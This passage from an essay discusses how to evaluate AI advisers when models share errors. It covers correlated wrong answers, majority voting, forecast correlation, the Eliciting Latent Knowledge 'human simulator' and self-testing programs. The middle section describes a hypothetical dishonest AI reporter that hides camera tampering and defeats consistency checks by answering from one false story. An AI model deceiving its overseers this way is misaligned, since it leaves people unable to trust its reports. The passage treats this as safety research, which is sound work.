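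Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Some wrong options are probably tempting enough to attract independent reporters too. Agreement is still weaker evidence when reporters tend to make the same mistake, whatever the reason.

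Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, design and size. An evaluator who picks the two best models for a cross-check may therefore get one of the least independent pairs. A model that grades other models' answers also tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

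Voting does not solve the problem of shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right about as often.

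Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation is 0.2. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other studies, so the comparison is rough.

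An evaluator can measure how much two models' errors overlap on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model several times and pairs up the runs. Among the pairs in which at least one model is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. For the two reporters with ten possible answers, this share would be 1.2% if they worked independently and 100% if one copied the other. The measured share shows roughly where two models fall between these extremes, at least on questions like those tested.

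### Whether lies are harder to keep consistent

A long series of passed checks would be evidence of honesty, even from a single AI adviser, if a dishonest AI system would contradict itself under enough questioning. People often assume that liars will, because a liar must fit each new lie to the earlier ones, while an honest witness only has to remember what happened.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered this idea for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond. One part predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train the reporter on cases in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters could do equally well in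 training:

- A *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor's computations imply has happened.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

They disagree when a thief tampers with the camera so skilfully that no viewer would notice. The human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. Its answers about that video can all be consistent with one another because they all describe what the viewer would believe happened.

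Comparing many situations might reveal more. In the report's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops the theft, but the diamond can also look safe because the camera has been compromised. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature that makes tampering much more likely. For these, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance of stopping the robber at 1%, and treats the two as unrelated, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

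A person who does not understand the feature thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely. When the diamond looks safe, this person concludes that one of the two probably happened, but not both. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about a quarter of all cases and a successful defence in another quarter, but almost never both. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. Developers could penalise this pattern, which the direct translator does not produce.

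But a dishonest reporter could also search for such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. The completeness theorems for causal models give a similar reason for doubt, since any answers that satisfy all the axioms are true in some model.

Training could still favour honest answers if cheating takes more computation than honesty. Christiano and colleagues doubt that cheating always does. If the predictor represents the world in a vast and unfamiliar way, translating its computations into human terms could take more work than simulating a person. They add that their argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may yet greatly reduce the computation honesty requires. The argument is theoretical and concerns systems that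 training might produce, rather than existing ones.

The common assumption about liars therefore seems right for someone who invents each lie separately and cannot predict the next question, but it does not hold for someone who can work out each new answer from a complete false story. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that picks one possible world consistent with the video and answers as if it were real. Its answers cannot contradict one another because they all describe the same possible world.

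### What a few known answers add

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they test a program without a trusted one to compare it with. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, warns that a second program may well contain the same mistake as the first. The guide describes an alternative by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who test a program against its own answers to random questions.

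Suppose a program should multiply whole numbers by 7. Multiplication by a fixed number is linear, which means that

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

The tester picks x and y at random and checks whether the program's answers satisfy this equation. A program that multiplies by 8 instead passes every time, because 8x + 8y = 8(x + y). But a tester who knows that 7 × 1 = 7 can expose it with one question.

Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, build a known answer into the test. Suppose a program is meant to multiply by 7. In binary, multiplying by 2ⁿ adds n zeros, so the tester can easily work out 7 × 2ⁿ. It then picks random numbers x below 2ⁿ and checks that the program's answers for x and 2ⁿ − x add up to this value. A program that multiplies by 8 instead fails the first check. About 800 rounds of this check and a version of the linearity check have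 at least a 75% chance of catching any program that is wrong on an eighth or more of the numbers. The number of rounds does not grow with the range of numbers.

Devadas and Rubinfeld also give a test for when the right multiplier is unknown. This test takes the multiplier from the program's own answer for 2ⁿ, so it accepts a program that multiplies by 8. The two tests use nearly the same checks, but only the one that uses an outside fact distinguishes the right linear function from a wrong one.

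Even agreement among a single program's answers can be good evidence of truth if the questions are random. Suppose a program is right on four-fifths of all numbers. To find its answer for a particular x, a tester splits x into two parts, x₁ and x − x₁, with x₁ chosen at random, and adds the program's answers for the parts. (If x₁ is larger than x, the sum wraps around, and the tester corrects for this.) Each part is a random number, so both answers are right at least three-fifths of the time, even if the program always gets x wrong. After enough random splits, the most common total is almost certainly right. There is no comparable way to split the economist's question into random questions whose answers don't depend on the adviser's beliefs about interest rates.

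A known answer helps so much here because linear functions on the whole numbers differ only in their multiplier. If a function has several inputs, the tester needs one known value for each. Causal models can differ in many more ways, so it matters which answers the evaluator knows. In the interest-rate example, the recorded facts settle nine of the 27 questions about R, B and J. The adviser that blames inflation for the fall in borrowing gets all nine right, because its four mistakes all concern a year without a rise.

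The recorded facts are more useful when the evaluator knows the causal graph. If the rate affects jobs only through borrowing, five answers determine all the others, and the record already settles three of them. The evaluator still needs to know whether borrowing would have fallen without the rate rise, and whether jobs would have been lost if borrowing had not fallen. Reliable answers to these two questions would settle the rest and expose the adviser's mistake.

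Nobody can observe those answers, so they have to come from other evidence and assumptions. Even a perfect experiment may not be enough by itself, as in the case of the patient who took a treatment and died.

The evaluator could also invent an economy, write out its equations and ask questions whose answers can be calculated from them. Good results would show that the adviser can reason from given equations, but not that it has the right equations for the real economy. Similarly, the human simulator is right on every question that people can check but wrong about hidden tampering. A known answer exposes errors elsewhere only if a valid rule connects it to the unknown answers, as the linearity rule connects 7 × 2ⁿ to every smaller number. If the evaluator can establish that borrowing would have held up without the rise, composition provides such a rule, and the adviser must give the same answer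 about jobs whether or not the question mentions borrowing.
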